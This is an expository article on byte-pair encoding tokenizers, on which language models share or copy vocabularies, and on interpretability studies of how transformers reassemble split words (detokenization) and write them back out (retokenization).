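# Shared tokenizers and the recurrence of word-assembly mechanisms in language models

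## How text becomes tokens, and why a model has to put words back together

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are strings from a fixed list, and each may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the network receives it, so the network has no direct access to the letters. Common words are usually a single token, but rarer words are split into several, which the early layers of the network combine into one internal representation of the word. Researchers call this computation detokenization, and it looks similar in many models. Many developers reuse the tokenizer of an older model, and the resulting shared vocabulary is one possible explanation for the similarity.

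Whole words are simpler units than pieces of words, but no fixed list can include every word. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this problem in translation networks, which then had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not translate names or compounds outside the list. Among 100 rare words from their German training text, they found 56 compounds, 21 names, and a few loanwords and words with a transparent ending. A translator could render most of these piece by piece. Single characters would cover every word, but they make the text much longer, which requires more computation and forces the network to carry information over longer distances. Sennrich and colleagues chose a compromise between words and characters called byte-pair encoding (BPE), which they adapted from a 1994 data-compression method.

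### Building a vocabulary by merging

BPE starts from single characters. At each step, it finds the most frequent pair of adjacent units in a corpus and merges that pair into a new unit wherever it occurs. It adds the new unit to the vocabulary and records the merge in an ordered list, stopping when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order they were learned.

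Suppose a corpus contains "newer" six times, "low" five times, "wider" three times, "lowest" twice and "now" once. The most frequent pair is "e" and "r", which occurs nine times, so "er" becomes a unit. The pairs "o–w" and "w–e" each occurred eight times at the start, but six of the "w–e" pairs were in "newer", where the "e" now belongs to "er". That leaves only two "w–e" pairs, so "ow" becomes a unit in the second round. In the third round, the most frequent pair is "l" and "ow", which occurs seven times, so "low" joins the vocabulary.

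Now run the same procedure on a corpus with "tower" five times, "power" four times, "owl" three times and "river" twice.

| Merge | First corpus | Second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r → er (9 times) | o + w → ow (12 times) |
| 2 | o + w → ow (8 times) | e + r → er (11 times) |
| 3 | l + ow → low (7 times) | ow + er → ower (9 times) |

The word "lower" occurs in neither corpus. The first list of merges takes it through "l, o, w, er" and "l, ow, er" to "low|er", where the bar marks a cut. The second list produces "l|ower". The first result happens to match English word structure and the second does not, but the algorithm built both lists only by counting, without using any information about stems or endings.

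The order of the merges matters as well as their products. If a vocabulary contains "low", "er" and "ower", then "lower" could be split into "low" and "er" or into "l" and "ower", depending on whether "low" or "ower" came earlier on the merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) describes the list as strictly richer than the vocabulary because it also records how each token splits and when it arose. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this record to estimate what text a tokenizer was trained on. The 52nd pair on the list must have been the most frequent pair in the training text after the first 51 merges, and thousands of such constraints together show what the text consisted of. The researchers estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer came from text that was about 99% English, and GPT-3.5's from text that was about 63% computer code. Two developers who run the same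 algorithm on different text should therefore expect different vocabularies, and identical vocabularies are a sign of copying.

A tokenizer normally gives one segmentation for any string, the canonical one, although its vocabulary would allow many others. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of a tokenizer that cuts "probability" into "prob|ability" and so never outputs the word letter by letter. Researchers can still feed a non-canonical segmentation to a model by hand, as Busigin and Pinter (2026) do in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. For example, "table" is a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, but they also present it as "ta|ble". They can then compare the model's representation of the split word with its representation of the intact word.

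### Spaces, bytes and the unmarked end of a word

Before standard BPE merges anything, a step called pre-tokenization uses a set of rules to divide the text into short stretches, usually at spaces and punctuation. Merges may not cross the boundaries between them. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite*, this is why "New York" cannot become a single token in most vocabularies, however often it occurs. The rules differ slightly between tokenizers. For example, GPT-2's always separate "we" from "'ll", while those of the multilingual model BLOOM allow "we'll" to become one token. Pre-tokenization therefore largely determines what counts as a word in detokenization, and the fragments a model later has to join nearly always come from a single stretch.

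The original version of BPE started from characters. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, estimates that full coverage of Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's scripts and symbols, would take over 130,000 base units before the first merge. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from bytes instead. A byte has only 256 possible values, and every character is a sequence of one or more bytes, so a byte-level vocabulary can spell any string. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. With bytes, however, the algorithm used up separate entries on "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so Radford and colleagues prohibited merges between different categories of character, such as letters and punctuation, with one exception for spaces.

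That exception lets the space before a word merge with the letters after it, a convention most later models follow. The first token of a word therefore usually includes the space, so "low" after a space is a different token from the "low" inside "below". Sennrich and colleagues had instead put a special symbol at the end of each word, which made the "er" that ends "lower" a different token from the "er" that begins "error". Pimentel and Meister list the GPT models, Pythia (a family of open research models) and Mistral among those that mark the start of a word but not its end.

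Suppose a tokenizer of this kind splits "Trending" into "Trend" and "ing". When a model has received the input up to "Trend", that input does not determine whether the word is complete. The word is complete if the next token begins with a space, but not if the next token is "ing". Sennrich and colleagues' convention would avoid this ambiguity because the finished word and the stem would be different tokens.

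Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, traced the effect in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Its tokenizer leaves "mat" whole and cuts "matron" as "mat|ron". By the chain rule of probability,

P("matron" | context) = P("mat" | context) × P("ron" | context, "mat").

The second factor cannot exceed one, so "matron" can never be more probable than "mat", even after "I was a", where "matron" clearly fits better. The oddness of "I was a mat in France" lowers the probability only one token later, when " in" has to compete with a very likely "ron". The probability of "mat" includes all the cases in which the word continues as "matron", and Oh and Schuler prove that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than one. They and Pimentel and Meister correct this by including the probability that the next token starts a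 new word, since these models have to predict where a word ends.

Studies of detokenization often refer to the last-subword position, which is the position of a word's final token. A researcher who has the whole text can identify it. The model has processed the whole word by that position, but the token itself doesn't indicate that it is the last one.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a number that selects one row from a large table. This row, the token embedding, is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2) that serves as the token's starting vector. It is the same every time the token occurs. When Busigin and Pinter feed Llama 2 the split words "po|or" and "err|or", "or" has the same starting vector in both, so any trace of "poor" or "error" at that position has to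 come from later computation.

That computation happens in a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. A running vector at each position, the residual stream, passes up through the stack, and every layer adds its output to it:

h = x + attention(x), then x′ = h + MLP(h).

Here x is the vector that enters the layer and x′ is the vector that leaves it. Because each layer only adds to this vector, a late layer can use what an early layer added, unless the layers in between have cancelled it.

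Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a vector called a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can attend to. The match between the query and each key determines the weight on the corresponding value, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. In these models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "Trend" does not change when "ing" arrives. The network can therefore form a representation of "Trending" only at "ing" or later, using information that attention brings from earlier positions.

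The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the output, to the residual stream. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others respond to several unrelated things, so looking for one neuron per word may fail. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image-model neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws, and reports that the problem is especially severe in language models.

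Attention as described so far does not account for token order, but a head must find the immediately preceding token to join "po" to "or". Models add information about order in one of three ways.

- **Learned absolute vectors.** The model stores one trained vector for each position number and adds it to the token embedding, so that "or" in second place starts from a slightly different vector than "or" in ninth place. A head that needs the previous token has to work out from two absolute numbers that they are neighbours.
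- **Rotary encoding (RoPE).** The model rotates each query and each key through angles proportional to its position before it compares them. The rotations partly cancel in the comparison, and only the distance between the two positions affects the score.
- **Distance penalty (ALiBi).** The model leaves the vectors alone and subtracts from each attention score an amount that grows in proportion to distance. Each head has its own rate, so some heads concentrate on near neighbours while others reach further back.

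When a model joins the pieces of a word badly, the effect is visible in its predictions. Busigin and Pinter split the word "advanced" in two ways. After "ad|vanced", Llama 2 made almost the same predictions as after the intact word, with continuations such as "technology". After "advance|d", it favoured "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word, "draft" or "diet", even though the second split looks more natural to a human reader. So the pieces do not automatically add up to the word, and the network must have learned something that turns a particular pair of vectors into "advanced".

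### Two ways of looking inside

Most of the evidence about this process comes from two techniques. The first, the logit lens, uses the model's final matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to see which token scores highest. If the vector at "ble" in the split word "ta|ble" scored highest for the single token "table" at the tenth layer, that would suggest that the model had assembled the word by then. The lens can only return strings in the vocabulary, so it can't identify a word that always takes several tokens. Even when it does find a word, later layers may not use it.

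Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular internal activation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies that activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of a single attention layer at "or" from a run on "po|or" into a run on "err|or", and near the top of the network the vector at "or" came to resemble the one for "poor". The copied activation caused this change, since nothing else in the second run was altered. The experiment doesn't show whether the network can also produce the same result in other ways.

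With tools like these, researchers have found word-joining components in many models. Elhage and colleagues reported that features in early layers often deal with words of several tokens, and Busigin and Pinter found a similar division of labour between attention and MLP in all twelve models they examined. But the models are not independent of one another, because some share a tokenizer. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-2's tokenizer as also used by Meta's OPT models, GPT-NeoX's by Pythia, and LLaMA's by Mistral. Models with the same tokenizer receive words split in the same places, and might develop similar components for that reason alone. However, any network that receives words in pieces and has to predict what follows may need such components, wherever the words are split. Either explanation would lead to similar components in many models, so the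 recurrence alone does not show which is right.

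## Which models share a tokenizer, and what exactly they share

A tokenizer's vocabulary, merge list and pre-tokenization rules are stored in a few files, which contain no part of a trained network. Meta trained its OPT models with GPT-2's tokenizer, so OPT received words split in the same places as GPT-2, but OPT's embeddings, attention heads and MLPs started from random values. If the two models join word fragments in a similar way, each learned to do so separately.

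### Four degrees of inheritance

Developers reuse different amounts of an earlier tokenizer. An exact copy has the same vocabulary, merges and rules, so it splits every text the same way. An extended copy keeps the old vocabulary and adds entries. If the new merges go at the end of the merge list, the tokenizer still applies all the old merges first, so an English word is split differently only where a new merge joins two pieces that the original left apart.

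A retrained vocabulary comes from running the same algorithm on different text, perhaps with similar rules and the same target size. It has many tokens in common with the original vocabulary, but a lot of the splits differ. Other tokenizers share only conventions, such as starting from bytes or attaching a space to the word after it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX

Several other models use GPT-2's vocabulary. OpenAI kept it for GPT-3, and according to Lotz and colleagues, Nvidia's Megatron and Meta's earlier model RoBERTa also use it. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, used it for GPT-Neo and GPT-J. For ordinary text these vocabularies are exact copies, but the networks differ. RoBERTa, for instance, receives a whole passage at once and fills in missing tokens rather than processing text from left to right, so information can also pass from later tokens to earlier ones.

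EleutherAI trained a new vocabulary for its next model. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) kept GPT-2's algorithm and vocabulary size but ran it on the Pile, the 825-gibibyte collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code on which they also trained the network. They added a token for each run of up to 24 spaces, so indented code takes fewer tokens. They also intended the new tokenizer to treat a word at the start of a text like a word after a space, which GPT-2's tokenizer does not do.

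The two vocabularies have 36,938 tokens in common, or 73.5%, so each contains 13,319 that the other lacks. The differences reflect the training text. The longest tokens in the GPT-NeoX vocabulary are mostly scientific terms such as "immunohistochemistry", while many of GPT-2's longest seem to be debris from over-represented websites. Black and colleagues also looked for the words on which the tokenizers disagree most. These are some of them, with the number of tokens each word needs:

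| Word | GPT-2 | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|
| hematopoietic | 6 | 1 |
| adenocarcinoma | 6 | 1 |
| asymptotic | 4 | 1 |
| Schwarzenegger | 1 | 5 |
| Bolshevik | 1 | 4 |
| crowdfunding | 1 | 4 |

In the sentence "The Bolshevik doctor studied hematopoietic cells," GPT-2's tokenizer would keep "Bolshevik" whole and split "hematopoietic" into six pieces, while GPT-NeoX's would split "Bolshevik" into four pieces and keep "hematopoietic" whole. Each network therefore has to assemble a word that the other receives as a single token.

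Such words are extreme cases, and the two tokenizers give similar totals on everyday prose. In examples from Black and colleagues, a news report about Theresa May takes 178 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 170 with the new one, and the opening pages of a novel take 224 and 228. The difference is far larger for a piece of indented web-page code, which takes 430 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 257 with the new one. The new tokenizer can encode sixteen spaces at the start of a line as a single token. On a held-out part of the Pile, it used about 10% fewer tokens, and roughly three-fifths of that reduction came from whitespace. The totals were almost equal on C4, a corpus of ordinary web pages used as an outside check.

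EleutherAI later reused the GPT-NeoX vocabulary for Pythia. Lotz and colleagues also list it for OLMo, the first fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and for DCLM, a model from a project on training data.

### LLaMA's vocabulary and the case of Mistral

Meta trained a smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for LLaMA and kept it for Llama 2. Lotz and colleagues report that Apple's OpenELM and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini use the same tokenizer. They also include Mistral in this group, but a count of the tokens suggests that Mistral uses a different one.

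*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) compares Llama 2's vocabulary with several others. Mistral's has 32,768 entries and contains 24,184 of Llama 2's 32,000, or 75.6%. An exact or extended copy would contain all or nearly all of them. The share is close to the 73.5% overlap between GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary EleutherAI trained from scratch. Mistral therefore seems to have trained its own vocabulary too, with a size and conventions similar to Llama 2's. However, Mistral has used more than one vocabulary and the comparison identifies the model only as "Mistral", so the first release of Mistral 7B may have had a different vocabulary from the one counted.

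In the same comparison, only 9,651 of Llama 2's tokens appear in Llama 3's vocabulary, although Llama 3's is four times as large. This count may be too low, because the two tokenizers write the space at the start of a token with different symbols. A comparison of the raw entries would count " low" in one vocabulary and " low" in the other as different tokens. None of the shared tokens in the sample printed beside the figures begins with a space, which is consistent with this explanation. The Mistral count should not have this problem, because Mistral's tokenizer writes the space as Llama 2's does.

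High overlap can also arise without copying. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared ten vocabularies by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens two vocabularies share divided by the number in at least one of them. Google's multilingual BERT and Meta's M2M-100 formed their own cluster, which the paper attributes mainly to similar languages and training text.

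### The copies of GPT-4's vocabulary

For Llama 3, Meta replaced its own vocabulary with an extended version of OpenAI's. Macijauskas (2024), in *Are Llama 3 and GPT-4 tokenizers the same?*, sorted both vocabularies by token number, compared them entry by entry, and found that the first 100,256 tokens were identical. After those, GPT-4's list ends with seven special markers, while Llama 3's continues to 128,256 entries. The first of the additions are fragments of scripts such as Arabic and Thai.

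*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), a study of American bias in language models, offers a more general way to tell copying from coincidence. It combines three measures for two tokenizers A and B:

- Coverage of A by B = tokens in both ÷ tokens in A.
- Rank agreement = shared tokens with the same number in both ÷ all shared tokens.
- Boundary identity = test strings that both cut in the same places ÷ all test strings.

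Comparing coverage in both directions reveals when one vocabulary is an extended copy of another. Llama 3's vocabulary contains practically all of GPT-4's tokens, but GPT-4's contains only about 78% of Llama 3's. Rank agreement is the least likely to occur by chance, because token numbers normally follow the order of the merges.

Boundary identity concerns what the network actually receives. The study measured it on 1,813 American word forms, such as "color" and "apartment", on their British counterparts, and on samples of other text. The table shows how often each tokenizer made exactly the same cuts as GPT-4's, in per cent:

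| Tokenizer | American forms | British forms | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 81.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | 99.17 | 99.06 | 99.83 |
| GPT-4o | 74.85 | 77.05 | 29.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.02 | 70.22 | 25.08 |
| Mistral Small | 65.47 | 66.91 | 10.00 |
| Falcon3 | 58.58 | 58.91 | 5.17 |
| Velvet | 20.63 | 35.58 | 9.08 |

Llama 3.3 splits only about 15 of the 1,813 American forms differently from GPT-4, so the 28,000 tokens Meta added hardly affect English. StableLM-2, from the British company Stability AI, splits every individual word as GPT-4's tokenizer does and gives all 100,256 shared tokens the same numbers, yet it splits almost a fifth of the generated texts differently. The merges can hardly be responsible, so the most likely explanation is that Stability AI copied the vocabulary but not the pre-tokenization rules.

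The percentages for generated text are low partly because a single different cut anywhere in a text counts as a mismatch. The results for single words matter more for detokenization, and here even unrelated tokenizers often agree. DeepSeek trained its own vocabulary, yet its tokenizer tokenizes two-thirds of the American forms exactly as GPT-4's does, presumably often because both vocabularies contain the whole word as one token. Two models with unrelated tokenizers therefore receive much of their English input in the same form. To study how a network handles different cuts, a researcher has to pick words that the tokenizers cut differently.

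### Which vocabularies recent models use

A model's family name does not reliably indicate its tokenizer. Meta's Llama models have had at least three vocabularies, since *TokDrift* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Llama 4 have less than half their vocabulary in common. OLMo started with the GPT-NeoX vocabulary, but *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* reports that OLMo 2 builds on GPT-4's. The overlap counts support this. A 100,278-token vocabulary labelled "OLMo" contains 9,580 of Llama 2's tokens, almost the same number as Llama 3's vocabulary does, which is expected if both descend from the same list.

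Many of the larger developers now have their own vocabularies. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* traced the origin of seven open models' tokenizers and classified five as independent: those of DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemma 3, Mistral Small, the Emirati Falcon3 and the Italian Velvet. The other two, Llama 3.3 and StableLM-2, had derived tokenizers. Companies still commonly reuse tokenizers across their own models, and *TokDrift* gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, whose tokenizers are identical.

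It is unclear whether tokenizer reuse has grown or shrunk. The study chose its models to compare varieties of English, with developers in six countries, so five out of seven is not a measured rate and does not show that borrowing from other companies is dying out. Smaller projects may also behave differently. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), a position paper, still describes reuse as the default in many training pipelines. None of these works counts copied tokenizers year by year or covers the leading open models released in 2026.

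### Why developers copy, and how little they write down

Copying a tokenizer is easy because the files are public. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that major companies publish their vocabularies and merge orders partly because customers pay by the token and want to check the count. Designing an alternative takes a lot of compute if a developer tests it properly. Lotz and colleagues compared six existing tokenizers by training otherwise identical models with them. The six runs at 2.7 billion parameters, a modest size, took almost 11,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors.

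The comparison also suggests that choosing a tokenizer carefully gains little for English. The larger models' average scores on reasoning tests ranged only from 54.7 to 56.3, and no tokenizer was consistently better at both model sizes. In translation, a model with 350 million parameters and the tokenizer of Aya 23, which covers 23 languages, did better than a model with 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-2's tokenizer, with an average error score of 8.7 against 9.6. So an English-language project loses little by borrowing a tokenizer, but a multilingual one may lose a lot. Meta's decision to extend GPT-4's vocabulary for Llama 3, rather than copy it unchanged, fits this pattern.

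A developer who continues training an existing model has an even stronger reason to keep its tokenizer, because with a new vocabulary the learned embeddings would no longer match the token numbers. The new model also inherits the original's weights, including any word-joining components, so the two are much more closely related than GPT-2 and OPT.

Copying a tokenizer can leave some tokens under-trained, because the borrowed vocabulary can contain strings that hardly occur in the new training text. Lotz and colleagues describe a broad consensus that a model and its tokenizer should ideally learn from the same kind of text. EleutherAI's savings on code and medical papers show the benefit of a matching vocabulary.

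Lotz and colleagues found that developers rarely document the exact rationale for such decisions, and it can be hard to establish even whether a tokenizer was copied. The Pythia models are an example. In the forum thread *Tokenizer `merges.txt` files*, pietrolesci asked whether Pythia's merge list was the same as GPT-NeoX-20B's, and EleutherAI confirmed that the tokenizers were exactly the same. An EleutherAI configuration file also lists GPT-NeoX-20B as the source. However, the same file turns off the option to add a space before the first word, which is hard to reconcile with Black and colleagues' description of how the tokenizer treats the start of a text. Another file might override this setting, but anyone who feeds single words to Pythia should still check which token the first word becomes.

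### What the relatives share besides a tokenizer

Related models rarely share only a tokenizer. Some pairs also have the same training text or almost the same architecture, and either could lead to similar components. The table lists the main combinations.

| Models | Tokenizer | Training corpus | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia | Same | Same (the Pile) | Very similar |
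| GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-J | Different | Same (the Pile) | Almost identical |
| GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo | Same | Different | Both use rotary encoding, other details differ |
| GPT-2 and OPT | Same | Different | Similar, both with learned absolute positions |
| GPT-2 and GPT-J | Same | Different | Learned absolute positions in GPT-2, rotary encoding in GPT-J |
| GPT-2 and RoBERTa | Same | Different | GPT-2 works left to right, RoBERTa in both directions |
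| LLaMA and Llama 2 | Same | Different mixtures | Very similar |
| Llama 2 and Phi-3-mini | Same | Different | Similar |
| GPT-4 and Llama 3 | Extended copy | GPT-4's unpublished | GPT-4's unpublished |

Matching components in Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B would be almost no evidence about the tokenizer's role, because their shared corpus and architecture could explain the match equally well. Models from different families can also share a vocabulary, as GPT-2 and OPT do, so counting families does not establish how many vocabularies a comparison covers. This matters for Busigin and Pinter's comparison of twelve models from eight families.

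GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B make a more useful comparison. EleutherAI trained both on the Pile with almost the same architecture, including rotary encoding, but GPT-J has GPT-2's vocabulary and GPT-NeoX-20B has the new one. If the two assemble words in the same way, a common vocabulary cannot be the reason. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differ in size (6 and 20 billion parameters), training code and number of training tokens. A match could also come from the Pile itself. Black and colleagues guessed that the shared training text was the reason both models improved unusually strongly when a prompt included worked examples.

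## Detokenization and retokenization: what the terms cover and where they were first seen

As names for something that happens inside a network, "detokenization" and "retokenization" go back to Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic. In 2022 they were trying to make the neurons of language models easier to study. They replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP with a softmax linear unit (SoLU). It uses the softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one:

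SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Four neurons with the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong activity suppresses weak activity. If all four have the value 1, each drops to a quarter. A feature spread thinly over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, while a feature concentrated in one neuron keeps it. With this change, human judges quickly found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, up from about 35%, in all but the largest model.

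### Neurons for "Trending" and "stragglers"

Elhage and colleagues then looked at the texts that most strongly activated individual neurons in models with 16 to 64 layers. One neuron in an early layer fired on "ing" when the token before it was "Trend". Many other early neurons also responded to multi-token words or compounds. Some responded to a single token in one context, such as "die" in German but not English text.

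Near the output, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that seemed to do the reverse. The models had no single token for "stragglers" and had to write it as "st", "rag" and "glers". A neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token. Another fired on "n" and made "app" more likely, which helps to write "n|app|ies". They compared such neurons to extra entries in the output vocabulary that become available only after certain tokens.

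These examples come from an informal exploration that the researchers describe as neither rigorous nor systematic, and they are not very confident in their reading of most individual neurons. They later warned that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly reveal little about what it does when it is less active. They also could not find most of these neurons in ordinary models. The late neurons are hard to interpret for another reason. "Rag" might simply follow "st" often enough for a neuron to learn the pair, whether or not the network represents "stragglers" anywhere.

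Elhage and colleagues do not name their tokenizer, but they describe their unmodified comparison models as identical to Anthropic's earlier ones. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced those earlier models with a vocabulary of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tokens. The models in both papers also have the same maximum text length and range of sizes. If the vocabulary was also the same, it was not an exact copy of GPT-2's, GPT-NeoX's or LLaMA's, which are all smaller. It could still have been an extended copy of GPT-2's, since neither paper lists the tokens. Detokenization was therefore probably first seen in a model outside the open lineages, but confirming this would require access to Anthropic's files.

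### What counts as detokenization

Elhage and colleagues used "detokenization" for any early computation that turns tokens into more meaningful units, including that of the neurons for "die", which do not join tokens. For a question about vocabularies, it is more useful to limit the term to joining a word's tokens into one representation.

A model has detokenized "Trend|ing" if the vector at the last-subword position, "ing", identifies "Trending" and later layers use that vector much as they would use the vector of a single-token word. In principle, a network could skip this step and never represent the word in a single vector, because its later attention heads could collect "Trend" and "ing" from their separate positions whenever the word mattered.

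Retokenization is the late-layer computation that turns an internally represented word into its tokens, one after another, for output. A neuron that has only learned that "rag" often follows "st" does not meet this definition, because it does not depend on a representation of the word.

Programmers also use "detokenization" for the much simpler job of turning a list of tokens back into text. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) uses the word this way, with an example in which "sam|pler", "sa|mp|ler" and "s|ample|r" all produce "sampler". A program only has to look up the string for each token and join them, which requires no neural network.

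### Frequent pairs, names, facts and spelling

Some other early-layer processes are easy to confuse with detokenization. A network may detect "of the", one of the most common word pairs in English, but the pair is not a word and has no meaning beyond its parts. Compounds such as "social security" are closer to words, because the two parts mean something different together than apart.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that respond to 21 such compounds in the Pythia models, which use GPT-NeoX's vocabulary. For "prime factors", a neuron had to fire on that pair but not on "prime" before another word or on "factors" after another word. They found many neurons that passed this test almost perfectly. But when they ran the models on far more text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated sequences. For one neuron that had seemed to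 detect "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest examples in ten billion tokens were the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe".

Token pairs almost have to share neurons, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 2.5 billion pairs and the smallest Pythia model has only about 12,000 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues showed how a network can still distinguish between pairs. They took three neurons from one layer that each responded to "social security" and to many other things. Because the other things differed from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. This method suits token pairs particularly well because only one pair can end at any given position, so there is little interference.

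This makes it plausible that early layers recognise a very large number of token sequences, including split words such as "Harvard", which the tokenizer splits into "Har|vard" when no space precedes it. But the evidence for the compounds is a correlation between neurons and text, which does not show that later layers use the signal. Most of the compounds also consist of whole words.

Busigin and Pinter compare split words and ordinary pairs more directly, by applying the activation patching from the "po|or" and "err|or" example to both. With split words in Llama 2, copying the output of one early attention layer moved the final representation 50.8% of the way towards the other word, compared with only 6.2% for ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Attention carries information from the previous token in both cases, but the final representation depends far more on that information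 when the tokens belong to one word. Compounds like "prime factors" would be a harder test than "the cat", because their parts also have to be understood together.

Detokenization can also be confused with the recall of factual knowledge, because models add that knowledge at the same position and at a similar depth. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work on names such as "Space Needle". A model cannot add information about Seattle at "Space", which might continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so that information accumulates at the name's final token. Detokenization identifies the word or name that the tokens form, and a later step adds what the model has learned about it. A probe that finds "Seattle" at the last token has therefore detected this added knowledge as well as detokenization.

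Detokenization also does not require information about spelling. If "ta|ble" and the single token "table" lead to the same vector, the model has assembled the word, whether or not that vector encodes that the third letter is "b". *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that even models given text one character at a time rebuild larger units internally and use them for later computation.

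### Words, nonwords and typos in Llama 2

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, carried out a much more systematic study, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They first tested whether the network represents real words differently from nonwords. They took 10,000 real words from the Gutenberg collection of books, each of which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two, three or four tokens. They made the nonwords by shuffling these tokens while keeping them in typical positions, so "ing" still tended to come last.

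At each layer, a classifier compared the vector at a string's last token with the four nearest vectors from labelled examples. Its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

A network that only detects frequent sequences of fragments might produce the same result. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, such as "h" in "un|h|appiness". Accuracy reached only 61%, even though "un|h" must occur at least as often as the whole word, so most of the signal appears when the word is complete. This does not entirely rule out the simpler explanation. Two random fragments are more likely than three to have occurred together somewhere in the training text, so a detector of familiar sequences might also do better with the whole word.

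The classifier's errors suggest that familiarity does matter. It mistook "Unitarianism" for a nonword and "nonwith" for a word. Kaplan and colleagues found that the real words it rejected were often rare and complex, and that the nonwords it accepted typically resembled real words.

The classifier shows only that Llama 2 separates words from nonwords. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the last vector also identifies the particular word by randomly splitting words that are single tokens in the vocabulary, for instance "cats" into "ca|ts". They used a version of the logit lens that compares each vector with the token embeddings instead of the output matrix, because they were looking for the current word, not the next one. At layer 15, the closest match for the last fragment's vector was the intact word in more than 80% of cases. The rate then declined, possibly because later layers prepare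 the next token. For 93.2% of the split words, the intact word was the closest match in at least one layer.

Each word came after 100 tokens of its original text, so the model might have guessed some words from context. Such guessing cannot explain most of the effect, since the rates were only slightly lower without the context.

They also introduced typos by swapping, deleting or inserting characters. "Development" without its "p" becomes "de|vel|oment", and with an extra "f" it becomes "dev|elf|op|ment". The closest match was the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, and in 66% in at least one layer.

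### From one vector back to several tokens

Kaplan and colleagues could not use the logit lens for words that have no single token, so they used Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from one run into a new prompt and lets the model continue. They prompted Llama 2 to repeat a word twice, with the vector in place of the word. When the vector came from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete original word in up to 64% of cases. Across all layers, it succeeded at least once for 77.4% of the words.

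This is also better evidence for retokenization than the neurons for "stragglers" and "nappies". The new prompt contains nothing of the original word except one vector, and from that vector the model produces several tokens in the right order. The network must therefore have represented the word before writing it out. The experiment doesn't show which components produce the tokens, or whether they resemble the neurons that Elhage and colleagues found.

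Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the network uses the assembled word. They asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries, with each country's name either intact or split in two. The model answered correctly for 95% of the intact names and 88% of the split ones. When the researchers removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Removing an equal number of MLP outputs at random reduced it to 74%, so some of the drop came from removing outputs at all, but most of it was specific to the name.

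A practical application supports the same conclusion. The researchers converted the assembled vectors into new vocabulary entries for Llama 2 and trained only a small adjustment to them, leaving the original network unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model. Accuracy was 47.3% when they built the new entries by averaging the embeddings of each word's fragments. The assembled vector therefore contains information that the average lacks, and the network can use the vector as an input even though it never received it as one during training.

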